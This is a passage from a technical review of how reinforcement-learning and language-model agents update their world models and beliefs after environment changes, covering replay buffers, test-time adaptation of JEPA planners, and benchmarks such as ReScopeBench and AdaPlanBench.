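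*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Keeping only recent data helped DreamerV3 after a permanent change in how its body moved. When the old conditions kept returning, agents with the full replay buffer recovered more strongly each time. When nothing changed, discarding old data lowered the score from 936 to 735. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) tested agents whose motors gradually weakened. An agent that trained on all its past data fell further and further behind, and limiting the buffer helped.

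Other recent work tries to prevent forgetting when an agent learns several tasks in turn. *ARROW* (2026) gives DreamerV3 two buffers of about 262,000 observations each, one for recent experience and one for a random sample of all experience so far. The second buffer works much like the reservoir sampling that failed in Mountain Car, so it might also keep outdated rewards after a local change.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later agent similar to adaptive linear Dyna. It describes each state and action with a large set of random features, only a few of which are active at a time. Much like the ideal agent, it corrects its model at every step and plans with the latest version. It learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, and did better than agents that had neural-network models and various protections against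 forgetting.

However, Liu and colleagues assume that the dynamics never change, and they give the agent the reward for each task. Their agent seeks the model that best fits all past observations, weighted equally. This weighting keeps the agent from forgetting, but it would also make the agent slow to accept a new barrier, like the robot that had passed the spot 100 times before the corridor was blocked.

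An agent with an accurate world model may still act badly. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all its experience. In all three runs, the agent lost much of its skill at the second task, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6. Yet its world model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had just after the agent learned the task.

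Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill by training the agent only on imagined runs. Dreamer's usual training method failed in all three cases. When the agent instead imitated the best quarter of its imagined runs, it recovered the skill every time.

This was a test of remembering old tasks, and no rewards changed, so it doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do on LoCA. But its result differs from the one on Reacher, where DreamerV2's usual training was enough once the model was right. If a newer agent failed LoCA, researchers would therefore need to check its reward predictions as well as its behaviour, because a better replay buffer would not help if the model was already correct.

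## What is gained by updating a pretrained world model at every step?

The most direct tests of constant updating run an agent twice with the same trained world model and planner, once with the model frozen and once with the agent correcting it while acting. Any systematic difference in success therefore comes from the updates. In most of these tests, the agent reaches more goals with updating, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Updating helps little when the frozen model is already good, and in one navigation task it made performance worse.

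### Training a model to adapt quickly

A neural network normally needs many examples to learn something new, which is little use to a robot that has just lost a leg. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to learn from a few. Their method relies on the gradient step, a small change to a network's weights in the direction that reduces its prediction error:

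θ′ = θ − α × (slope of the error on the last M observations)

Here θ (theta) stands for the original weights, θ′ for the changed ones and α for the step size. Training adjusts θ until the *changed* weights predict the next observations well. Training therefore produces starting weights that a single step can greatly improve.

At each time step, the agent calculates θ′ from its last 16 or 32 observations, plans with it, and then goes back to θ. It doesn't have to detect that something has changed, because older observations soon drop out of the calculation.

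Nagabandi and colleagues compared this agent, whose model was trained for adaptation, with two agents that used an ordinary model. One kept the model frozen, and the other updated it with one gradient step at every time step. The updated model handled unfamiliar conditions better than the frozen one but did worse when the robot had to adapt fast, for example when a leg failed mid-run, so constant updating alone was not enough. The model trained for adaptation beat both in every simulated test. In the test where a simulated cheetah ran across floating blocks, this model even beat an ordinary one trained on unlimited data from that environment.

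The researchers also trained a small six-legged robot with about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces. It could then follow a path with a leg missing, across a slope, or while pulling a load, although its training data included none of these. On the three training surfaces, it did about as well as a robot with a frozen model.

### AdaJEPA's loop

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updated models that plan from camera images and were not specially trained to adapt. These models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. An encoder turns each image into a latent state z, much like the hidden states in MuZero and PlaNet, and a predictor f estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder and predictor both learn from recordings without rewards.

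The user sets a task by providing an image of the goal. The planner then looks for the action sequence with the lowest goal-distance cost:

cost = Σ wₖ ‖ẑₖ − g‖²

Here ẑₖ is the latent state the model predicts after k steps, g is the latent state of the goal image, and wₖ is the weight on step k. ‖ẑₖ − g‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the components of the two states.

AdaJEPA repeats four steps:

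1. Plan 25 actions, in five chunks of five.
2. Carry out the first chunk and observe the result.
3. Take one gradient step to reduce the prediction loss on the five most recent transitions.
4. Plan again with the updated model.

The latent prediction loss is the average, over those transitions, of

‖f(zᵢ, aᵢ) − zᵢ₊₁‖²

where aᵢ is the chunk of actions the agent carried out and zᵢ₊₁ is the latent state of the image it then saw. The agent needs no rewards or labels for this, because the world supplies the right answer. The gradient step treats zᵢ₊₁ as a fixed target. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the loss by giving every image the same latent state. AdaJEPA normally changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and it restores the original weights at the start of each episode.

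The loop is close to the ideal agent's, but it updates the world model once per five-action chunk rather than after every raw observation. If the first action in a chunk runs into a barrier, the agent carries out the other four before it can learn from the collision. An episode of 100 actions therefore has only 20 updates.

### How many more goals does the agent reach?

Wang and colleagues tested AdaJEPA on pushing a block into a target position and on steering a point through a maze. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar later tested it on block pushing with blurred, darkened and otherwise distorted images (*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

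| What differs from training | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (familiar block shapes) | 51 | 81 |
| New block shapes | 36 | 52 |
| Corrupted images | 47.8 | 60.7 |
| New maze layouts | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| A lighter body in the maze | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Stronger damping in the maze | 76.0 | 78.7 |

The maze results come from a planner that samples action sequences. With a planner that improves one sequence by gradient steps, AdaJEPA raised success on new layouts from 53.3% to 66.0% when it updated the predictor's last layers, and to 78.7% when it updated the first layers instead.

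In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the block-pushing comparison on seven shapes with both planners. Updating helped in all 14 combinations of shape and planner, by 12 to 39 points.

The gains from adapting to changed physics are much smaller. With 150 episodes per condition, a difference of three or four points could be due to chance, although the two later groups also found small gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the frozen model can infer how the body now moves from the last three frames, which it receives as input. The recurrent network in the two-step task similarly adapted without further training.

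The largest gain in the table is on familiar shapes, where nothing had changed, so updating evidently makes up for poor training as well as for a new environment. With updating, a model trained on only 1,000 recordings of a single shape rose from 28% to 61% on that shape. A frozen model trained on 64,000 recordings of four shapes scored 54% on those shapes. For better models on the standard T-shaped block, updating added between 0.7 and 7.3 points.

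Updating did not help with every change. When Mete and colleagues turned the pusher red, AdaJEPA raised success from 53.6% to 77.6%, but when they recoloured either the block or the marker that shows where it belongs, success fell by an average of 2.4 points. The block and the marker have the same shape, so the model probably relies on colour to tell them apart.

Updating the model at every step takes very little time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, each update added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to a re-planning step that already took 0.24 to 9.5 seconds. The updated agent often reached its goal in fewer steps, so it could finish sooner despite the added time.

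### Does the frequency of updates matter?

A comparison with a frozen model shows that updating helps, but not how often the agent should update. Niu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by adapting the method of *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which keeps its updates from one episode to the next, and testing it at two update frequencies. With the original settings, it updated about once every 13 chunks. The second version was the same except that it updated after every chunk.

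| Task (sampling planner) | Every 13 chunks | Every chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks | 57.7 | 63.0 |
| Familiar maze | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| New maze layouts | 58.9 | 74.2 |

The faster version also took about 13 times as many gradient steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more frequent updates from the effect of more training. Making the slower version's steps ten times larger closed about half the gap on new layouts and none of it on block pushing, but larger steps are not equivalent to more steps. A cleaner test would give both versions the same number of steps and vary only the timing.

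Nobody in these experiments updated the model after every raw action. Niu and colleagues tried training on all five images from each chunk, where AdaJEPA uses only the last. This raised success on block pushing by an average of 1.1 points, so the images in between added little information on this task, where the block moves smoothly. They might add more in tasks where a single action can cause a collision with a wall.

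### What do the updates correct?

To find out why AdaJEPA works, Niu and colleagues reset the simulator to the same state nine times, carried out a different chunk of actions each time, and compared each result with the model's prediction. The average of the nine errors is the *offset*, the part of the error that all actions share. The rest of each error is the *action-dependent* error.

Suppose the model's errors for three actions are 1, 2 and 3 centimetres to the right. The offset is their average, 2 centimetres, and subtracting it leaves action-dependent errors of −1, 0 and 1 centimetres. In the frozen model, the offset made up between 43% and 79% of the squared error, depending on the block's shape.

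At first sight a shared error looks harmless. If a model added 2 to the *score* of every action, the ranking would stay the same. But here the planner scores each action by how close its predicted outcome is to the goal. If z(a) is the true outcome of action a, b the offset and d(a) the action-dependent error, the model predicts z(a) + b + d(a), and the distance the planner tries to minimise is

‖z(a) + b + d(a) − g‖ = ‖z(a) + d(a) − (g − b)‖

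Adding a constant offset b to the model's predictions has the same effect as moving the goal from g to g − b. Suppose a block has to reach position 10 on a line, and every position the model predicts is 2 too high. The planner chooses a push that the model predicts will end at 10, and the block stops at 8. Planning again doesn't help, because the model now predicts that a block left alone at 8 will be at 10. Once an update subtracts 2 from the predictions, the planner pushes the block the rest of the way.

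In the frozen model's failed episodes, the final miss tended to point in the direction expected from this account, but only loosely. The cosine between the two directions (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation) was 0.41 for the T-shaped block and 0.22 for an I-shaped block that the model had not been trained on.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Niu and colleagues ran a version of AdaJEPA that updates only the predictor, and after each update they measured how far its predictions had moved on average over many actions. Adding only this average shift to the frozen model's predictions recovered 91% of the gain, or 25.7 of 28.3 points across the two shapes. When they removed the shift from the updated model and kept everything else it had learned, it did slightly worse than the frozen model.

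A method without any neural-network training achieved about 70% of AdaJEPA's gain by averaging the frozen model's recent errors and subtracting that average from every prediction. It raised success from 48.7% to 72.0% on the T shape and from 24.7% to 40.7% on the I shape.

AdaJEPA therefore learns little about how the effects of different actions compare. On the I shape, it cut the squared offset to 46% of its original size but the action-dependent error only to 93%. These measurements cover two shapes in one task, and the split between offset and action-dependent error may differ in other tasks.

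In the blocked corridor, the robot's old model predicts that moving forward gains one cell, waiting gains none, and moving back loses one. At the barrier, moving forward gains nothing, so the model is wrong by one cell for that action alone. An update that subtracted one cell from every prediction would correct the prediction for moving forward, but the model would then wrongly predict that waiting loses one cell and moving back loses two. Moving forward would still look best, so the robot would keep pushing. To turn round, it has to learn that only the effect of moving forward has changed.

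### Adding optimism about the goal

AdaJEPA also learns only from the actions its planner chooses, so it can stay wrong about the ones that would reach the goal, which is the problem Borkar and Varaiya identified. Mete and colleagues addressed it with Kumar and Becker's bias towards models that promise more reward. Their method, OpTTA, updates the model to reduce

prediction loss + α × (average goal-distance cost of the planner's candidates)

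The candidates are the 200 action sequences from the planner's last round of sampling. OpTTA keeps these actions fixed and changes the model's weights so that the actions appear to end nearer the goal. The prediction loss limits this optimism, because if a promising plan fails, the agent observes the failure and the next update corrects the model. The optimistic term's coefficient α starts at zero and grows during the episode. After about eight re-plans, the term affects the model's weights half as strongly as the prediction loss does.

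Over eight sets of tests in which only the predictor could change, OpTTA raised success by an average of 13.5 points over the frozen model, while AdaJEPA raised it by 6.9. When the encoder could change too, OpTTA's gain was again 13.5 points and AdaJEPA's was 7.5. The table shows five of the eight predictor-only sets.

| Test | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, corrupted images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
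| Reacher, corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Pushing new shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze with changed physics | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| TwoRoom, corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Optimism helped most when the images were corrupted and added only about three points on new shapes. To check whether the direction of the bias mattered, Mete and colleagues reversed its sign, so that the updates made plans look slightly worse. In one test with darkened images, this reversed version succeeded 32.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for AdaJEPA and 76.0% for OpTTA.

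Part of this gap depends on which layers the agent updates. When both methods updated the first block of the predictor instead of the last, AdaJEPA reached 68.7% and OpTTA 72.7% in the same test. The best layers to update also varied between tasks, so OpTTA's average advantage may come partly from being less sensitive to a poor choice.

OpTTA added little computing time for two of the three kinds of model. For the third, which has a much larger latent state, the update took 2.3 seconds, nearly as long as the planning. Using only the 30 best candidates cut the update time to 0.35 seconds.

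In TwoRoom, a navigation task, both methods did worse than the frozen model. With uncorrupted images, the frozen model succeeded in 93.6% of episodes, AdaJEPA in 93.2% and OpTTA in 91.2%. Updating did more harm with corrupted images, and the most with blur, where success fell from 68.7% to 59.4% when AdaJEPA could also change the encoder. Mete and colleagues do not identify the cause. The two-room setting may not be the cause, because *JEPA-TTT* reports gains from updating in a two-room task where the dynamics had changed and the agent kept its updates over many episodes. Still, an agent can't assume that reducing prediction error on its latest moves will improve its plans.

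### Which updates should the agent keep?

AdaJEPA and OpTTA both discard what they have learned when an episode ends. An ideal agent would have no reason to discard a true lesson, but a similar learner tested by Niu and colleagues did worse when it kept its updates. Over 150 episodes, its success was 10.2 points lower on the T shape and 12.2 points lower on the I shape than when it was reset after every episode. With longer episodes on the T shape, the gap grew from 10.7 points in the first 50 episodes to 24.0 in the last 50.

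The reason is that the offset depends on where the pusher and the block are. It changes slowly within an episode, so a correction from one chunk still suits the next. A new episode usually starts somewhere else, where the offset points in an unrelated direction. If the old correction c is as large as the new offset b and unrelated to it, subtracting it leaves a squared error of

‖b − c‖² ≈ ‖b‖² + ‖c‖² = 2‖b‖²

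which is twice what the frozen model would have had. Niu and colleagues measured an increase of 1.86 to 1.97 times. On the I shape, an agent that reused the previous episode's average error succeeded only 16.0% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the frozen model.

The agent applies a correction in places where it was never true, which is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting. Resetting is a crude remedy for not knowing where a correction applies. An agent that has seen enough episodes can do better by learning to predict the offset from the state. States from different episodes had similar offsets (cosine 0.57 to 0.71) when they were close together, but fewer than one pair in 500 was that close, so learning this takes many episodes. Action-dependent errors also take many episodes to learn, because the agent tries only one chunk of actions in each state it visits.

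Niu and colleagues therefore combined two learners in a method called sft-JEPA. The fast learner changes the last part of the predictor, takes five gradient steps after every chunk, and resets at the start of each episode. The slow learner adjusts a small set of extra weights spread throughout the predictor. It takes two gradient steps after each episode, on a random sample from all past episodes, and never resets. The planner uses both sets of changes together.

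On the I shape, the frozen model succeeded in 24.7% of episodes and AdaJEPA in 52.0%. After 100 earlier episodes of training, sft-JEPA's slow learner succeeded in 55.3% on its own and 77.3% with the fast learner. This comparison favours sft-JEPA because it had trained on the I shape for those 100 episodes, while AdaJEPA retained nothing from one episode to the next. With the sampling planner, averaged over all seven shapes and counting from the first episode, sft-JEPA scored 78.1% and AdaJEPA 65.0%. AdaJEPA's score rose to 73.6% when it took five gradient steps per chunk, as sft-JEPA does, so the number of steps accounts for much of that difference.

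Keeping updates worked better than resetting them when the same conditions returned. In the maze tests, five new layouts recurred about 30 times each, and a fast learner that was never reset scored 7 to 12 points higher than one that was. *JEPA-TTT* kept its updates over 500 episodes and improved on the frozen model under all eight changes in dynamics. Its best score was 153% higher on average. On six of the eight changes, it came close to or slightly beat a model trained on 3,000 episodes from the changed environment.

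Researchers tested the two cases separately on a simulated robot arm that presses buttons. In one condition, they rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 60 degrees in every episode. In the other, they chose a new angle for each episode and also simulated wear in the arm's joints.

| Learner | Same rotation every episode | New rotation each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Fast learner, reset | 40.0 | 29.3 |
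| Slow learner, kept | 40.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 50.0 | 30.7 |

The two learners performed equally well alone when the rotation was fixed, and combining them improved the results. When the rotation kept changing, nearly all the benefit came from the learner with forgetting.

An agent usually can't tell in advance which kind of change it will meet. If it has only one learner, resetting is the safer choice on tasks like these. Resetting is also safer for the fast part of sft-JEPA, because never resetting that part lowered sft-JEPA's score by about 16 points on block pushing, while resetting it lowered the score by only 3 to 6 points on the recurring mazes.

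Because the slow learner trains on every past episode, it would keep training on outdated data if the world changed permanently. A smaller memory might limit this problem. On block pushing, keeping only the 2,048 most recent training examples lowered success by about one point, though that test included no permanent changes.

Resetting also requires someone to mark where one episode ends and the next begins, and a robot in continuous use gets no such signal. Nagabandi and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by returning to its starting weights at every time step and relearning from its last few observations, but it therefore retains nothing from older ones.

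## Do language-model agents revise their beliefs and plans when the world changes?

Language-model agents can revise their beliefs after a single observation, without any training, but they don't do it reliably. In one test, agents usually recorded a change correctly once they had looked up the new facts. In other tests, agents often failed to detect a change, or respected new restrictions but couldn't find a good plan that satisfied them.

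### Learning from text instead of training

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. An agent built on one reads about its situation, writes a command, and reads the result. Its context is the text it can currently read. New text in the context can change the agent's next action even though the network's weights stay fixed, much as the recurrent network on the two-step task kept adapting after its weights stopped changing. The context has a limited length and is usually lost when the conversation ends, so many agents also write notes to read later.

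Suppose such an agent controls the parcel robot in the nine-cell corridor, and its notes contain the line "delivery at the right end gives a reward of 3". After a delivery that gives 0.4, it corrects only that line. It can then use the new number when planning from any cell. It has no stored value for each cell to correct, so one observation could be enough to change its decisions everywhere, as in the ideal agent.

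This works only if the agent notices the lower payment, corrects its notes, and uses the correction when it plans. If it adds a new line without deleting the old one, its notes contradict each other, like a replay buffer that still holds stale data.

### Noticing that a rule has changed

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure called WorldTest. An agent first explores a world without rewards and can reset it at any time. It then gets a task in a modified version of that world. The paper's benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each: filling in a hidden part of a picture, reaching a given arrangement, and reporting when one of the world's rules changes.

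The evaluation covered five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, at 39.9% overall. The human score was 90.2%, but this is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so it is higher than an average person's score. All six models are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning but only 19.8% on detecting changes. An agent gets 100% for reporting a change at the right step and 0% for reporting it too early. Reporting it twice as far into the run as it happened gets 71%, and even an extremely late report gets about 20%. The model's average was about what an agent would get by reporting every change extremely late. If it caught some changes promptly, it must have scored zero on many others.

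In most of these worlds, the change was not hard to trigger. An agent acting at random triggered it within 1,000 steps with an average probability of 80%. The models were also told in advance that a rule would change, which made the change easier to notice than an unannounced one.

The models explored less systematically than people. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together made up less than 7% of the actions of any of the first five models. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, which suggests they were testing hypotheses. Even so, the five models each triggered between 69% and 83% of the worlds' rules at least once. The share of rules a model triggered accounted for at most 16% of the variation in its scores between worlds, so missing observations were probably only part of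 the problem.

Warrier and colleagues also found that some models still used a learned rule to predict the hidden part of the picture after writing that an observation contradicted that rule. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they reached their answers.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent has a poor world model. A program with the exact rules of every world also did worse than people on all three kinds of task, because it relied on simple search and random test actions.

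### Silent changes in familiar software

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, many of them much newer, on unannounced changes. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, simulates 18 applications, such as ticket booking and file storage, in each of which an agent works through 16 to 32 tasks. Every task starts with a new conversation, so the agent can carry over only its notes and records of earlier tasks. Between one and three times, part of the application changes. For example, a delivery folder may move while the rules for deliveries stay the same. A limited budget keeps the agent from exploring everything again.

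The table gives the results for four models on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the percentage of necessary corrections the agent had made in its notes after the first task affected by a change.

| Model | Average without notes | Average with notes | First task after a change | Corrections made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
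| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |

Gemini 4 Argon made at least as many corrections after the first task as any other model. A missing correction was not always a failure, because a single task may reveal only part of a change.

Huang and colleagues separated slow revision from forgetting by following 487 cases in which an agent had correctly recorded the facts that were about to change and at least one related fact that would stay the same. Over the next four tasks, the share of new facts recorded in the notes rose from 21% to 65%, while between 88% and 91% of the facts that were still true remained correct. The agents were therefore slow to replace outdated facts, but they avoided most of the catastrophic forgetting that occurred in DreamerV2 when researchers emptied its replay buffer.

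In the file-storage application, the researchers could also check whether an agent had looked up the new fact. Each column of the table covers the same 122 facts, counted separately for each model, starting with the first task after the change.

| State of the new fact | Task 7 | Task 8 | Task 9 | Task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the notes | 13 | 59 | 91 | 92 |
| Looked up, never recorded correctly | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
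| Recorded correctly, then lost | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Not looked up | 101 | 54 | 14 | 4 |

Most of the delay came before the agent looked up the new fact. By task 10, agents had looked up 118 of the 122 facts, and for 104 of them the notes were correct by the end of the task in which the agent first looked up the fact. An agent may still have suspected a change before looking, for instance from an error message.

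In task 7, for example, GPT-5.5 tried to deliver a file to the old folder, got an error, and noted that the saved destination might be out of date. In task 9 it found the new folder, corrected the saved destination, and kept five other details that were still valid. It then made five deliveries of the same kind without looking anything up again.

Other agents failed to keep their notes up to date. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recorded new folder identifiers in one set of notes but left the old ones in another. Qwen3.8-Max recorded the new identifiers correctly in task 8, but its notes no longer contained them after task 10.

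Agents usually acted correctly once their notes were right. In the two applications where the researchers could trace this, agents completed 95.3% of requests when their notes contained everything they needed and 71.3% when something was missing, excluding the first task after each change. In most of the failures with complete notes, the agent never submitted the request.

One such failure came from too much checking. GPT-5.4 had 17 units to correct four medical records, with each correction using 2 units and each lookup using 5. Its notes contained everything it needed, but also a warning that one record had earlier been inactive. It used 15 units on three lookups, which left enough for only one correction. Claude Opus 5.5 relied on its notes and made all four corrections with 8 units.

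### When a new fact calls for a new plan

In ReScopeBench, an agent can often repeat a familiar procedure with one corrected detail. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder kind of revision, where the agent has to find a different way to do the task. It evaluates ten models on 307 household problems with hidden restrictions. The agent learns about a restriction only after proposing a plan that breaks it. For example, if it suggests ironing a creased suit, it may learn that there is no iron, or that the user is worried about tools that produce high heat. The world doesn't change, so the test measures how agents respond to new information, not whether they notice a change.

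A plan succeeds if it satisfies every restriction and language-model judges rate it feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. The results separate plans that break restrictions from plans that are poor in other ways. The table shows how each model's attempts ended, in percent.

| Model | Success | Restrictions satisfied, but poor plan | Restrictions not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
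| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.5 | 41.4 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5 | 56.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.9 | 62.2 | 19.9 |

GPT-5 scored highest of the ten models. For all four models in the table, poor plans caused more failures than broken restrictions did.

To test whether the agents were simply forgetting the restrictions, Liu and colleagues gave four models a list of all the known ones at every turn. The share of plans that satisfied the restrictions typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models.

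In another experiment, the researchers told agents what was wrong with their poor plans. The success rate rose by about 10 points, but when the agents corrected the latest fault, they often broke restrictions that their earlier plans had satisfied. The share of plans that satisfied the restrictions fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and about 40 for two open ones.

### Should experience go into the context or the weights?

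An agent can also learn from experience by changing the language model's weights, as AdaJEPA does with its world model. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with adapting in context, where the agent keeps records of earlier attempts. The comparison used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments, with five task orders per environment. To change the weights, the agent used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes an action sequence more likely if it earned more reward than the average of several attempts at the same task.

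| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| Weights only (GRPO) | 37.0% |
| Context only (best version) | 49.4% |
| Both (best version) | 51.6% |

The difference between the last two methods could be due to chance, since their standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 points. But adding GRPO improved the average for all four ways of choosing which attempts to keep in context. An alternative training method, which taught the model to imitate the answers it gave after seeing extra feedback, did slightly worse when used alone than no adaptation.

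Nothing changes in these environments, so the study can't show whether agents notice or revise outdated beliefs. However, agents with earlier attempts in context looked up less information and skipped useful checks, which could make changes harder to notice. Looking up less did save time when the information was familiar. On the last database task of one run, none of the 16 attempts tried a query before submitting an answer, while the agent without adaptation did so every time. Adding GRPO brought back much of this checking, and the agents still looked up familiar information less often than without adaptation.

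The best-scoring way of filling the context would also be risky in a changing world. The agent kept successful attempts until the context was full and then added no more, so it could keep reading outdated ones indefinitely. Another version dropped the oldest attempts to make room and scored almost as well, at 47.9%, but after a local change it would discard useful attempts along with outdated ones, as an ordinary replay buffer does.

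### Tests borrowed from psychology

Researchers have also given language models the two-step task, which tests for planning by measuring how wins after rare transitions affect the next choice. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded from GPT-3's choices that it used a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a set of standard tests for language models and ran it 100 times, with 20 rounds per run. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't show how the models made their choices, since Akam and colleagues showed that fixed rules can produce the same pattern of choices as planning.

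*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) recorded the internal activity of Llama, an open language model, while it processed the two-step task and a grid world. In contrast to the GPT-3 result, it reports signs of temporal-difference learning, the kind of step-by-step value correction that Q-learning uses. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Llama and GPT-3 may work differently.

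A card-sorting test measures more directly whether an agent gives up an old belief. The player must work out a sorting rule, which later changes without warning. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a language model made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by breaking one at random. Some errors from sticking to an old rule are unavoidable, because the player can't know the rule has changed until a choice fails.

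ReScopeBench tests how newer models handle changed routes. In two applications, the change affected which tools would complete a job, or in what order. In four others, items moved or got new identifiers. The advantage of having notes fell by about 36 points after each kind of change. By the fourth affected task, it had almost fully recovered where items had moved or got new identifiers, but was still 8.7 points lower where the required tools or their order had changed. This fits the idea that changed routes are harder to learn than changed details, but the applications also differed in other ways.

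### Does learning in context amount to planning?

Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, suggest that they can use a record of exploration to find routes they haven't seen. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained transformers on many simulated mazes. The network received a record of exploration in a new maze and its current position, and had to choose the best next action. In a 5-by-5 grid, it usually reached the goal after seeing the reward once. When it had seen only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

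The researchers found that the network computed the coordinates of its position and the goal, calculated the direction between them, and moved that way. This method is simpler than the planning a psychologist might see in the behaviour. When the researchers blocked the network's access to memories of the places in between, it still chose correctly. The method was enough because all the training grids had the same layout. If a barrier appeared, the agent would presumably keep moving into it.

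In mazes that branched like trees, the network marked the memories that lay on the path from the entrance to the goal. When it had to choose, it checked whether any memory of its current position was marked, and if none was, it went back towards the entrance. The network therefore did much of the computation before the choice, as Dyna does in its background planning. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network's methods are neither standard planning nor standard model-free learning. They contrast this with *Learning to reinforcement learn*, where the evidence for model-based behaviour came from choices alone. They accept that other training could produce more typical planning.

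Training data can determine which method a network learns. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 to navigate grids. A version trained on random walks formed a map-like representation of position, while versions trained on efficient routes to goals continued to rely on the sequence of directions they had followed. This reliance on the path is similar to the way a policy-dependent model depends on an agent's habits.

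A transformer can also learn in context without a world model. Liang and Lai (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* that a simplified transformer block can carry out a version of Sarsa on the experience in its context. The networks they trained learned weights that matched the construction in the proof.

None of these small networks writes out its reasoning before acting, as large language models can, so their methods may not work for the agents in ReScopeBench or AdaPlanBench.

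### Prior knowledge, hints and limited memory

A language model may already know a task from its training data. The two-step task dates from 2011, so descriptions of it and of how a planner should respond were available long before these models were trained. In AutumnBench, 14 of the 43 worlds resemble known board games or puzzles. ReScopeBench controls for this better because each model also does the same tasks without keeping notes. No model averaged more than 26 without notes, so general knowledge of such software wasn't enough.

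Prompts can also hint at the right behavior. The prompt for Llama's two-step task began by calling the model an "optimal reinforcement learning agent". In ReScopeBench's file-storage tasks, the instructions told agents to reuse saved details unless tool results showed they were out of date, which suggests that they might be. On a small set of AutumnBench problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% depending on how the prompt was worded, though some of this variation was probably chance.

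Finally, an agent may fail because it lacks space. With only 20 rounds, a language model sees about six rare transitions in the two-step task, whereas Daw and colleagues gave each person 201 trials. ReScopeBench limits an agent's general notes to 16,000 characters, so some corrections may have been dropped to make room for other facts. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest context that lets a transformer exactly reproduce a given number of temporal-difference updates. Accepting a small error can save much of this space. In one task, a context accurate to within 0.01 was 88.7% smaller than the summary statistics the standard method needs.
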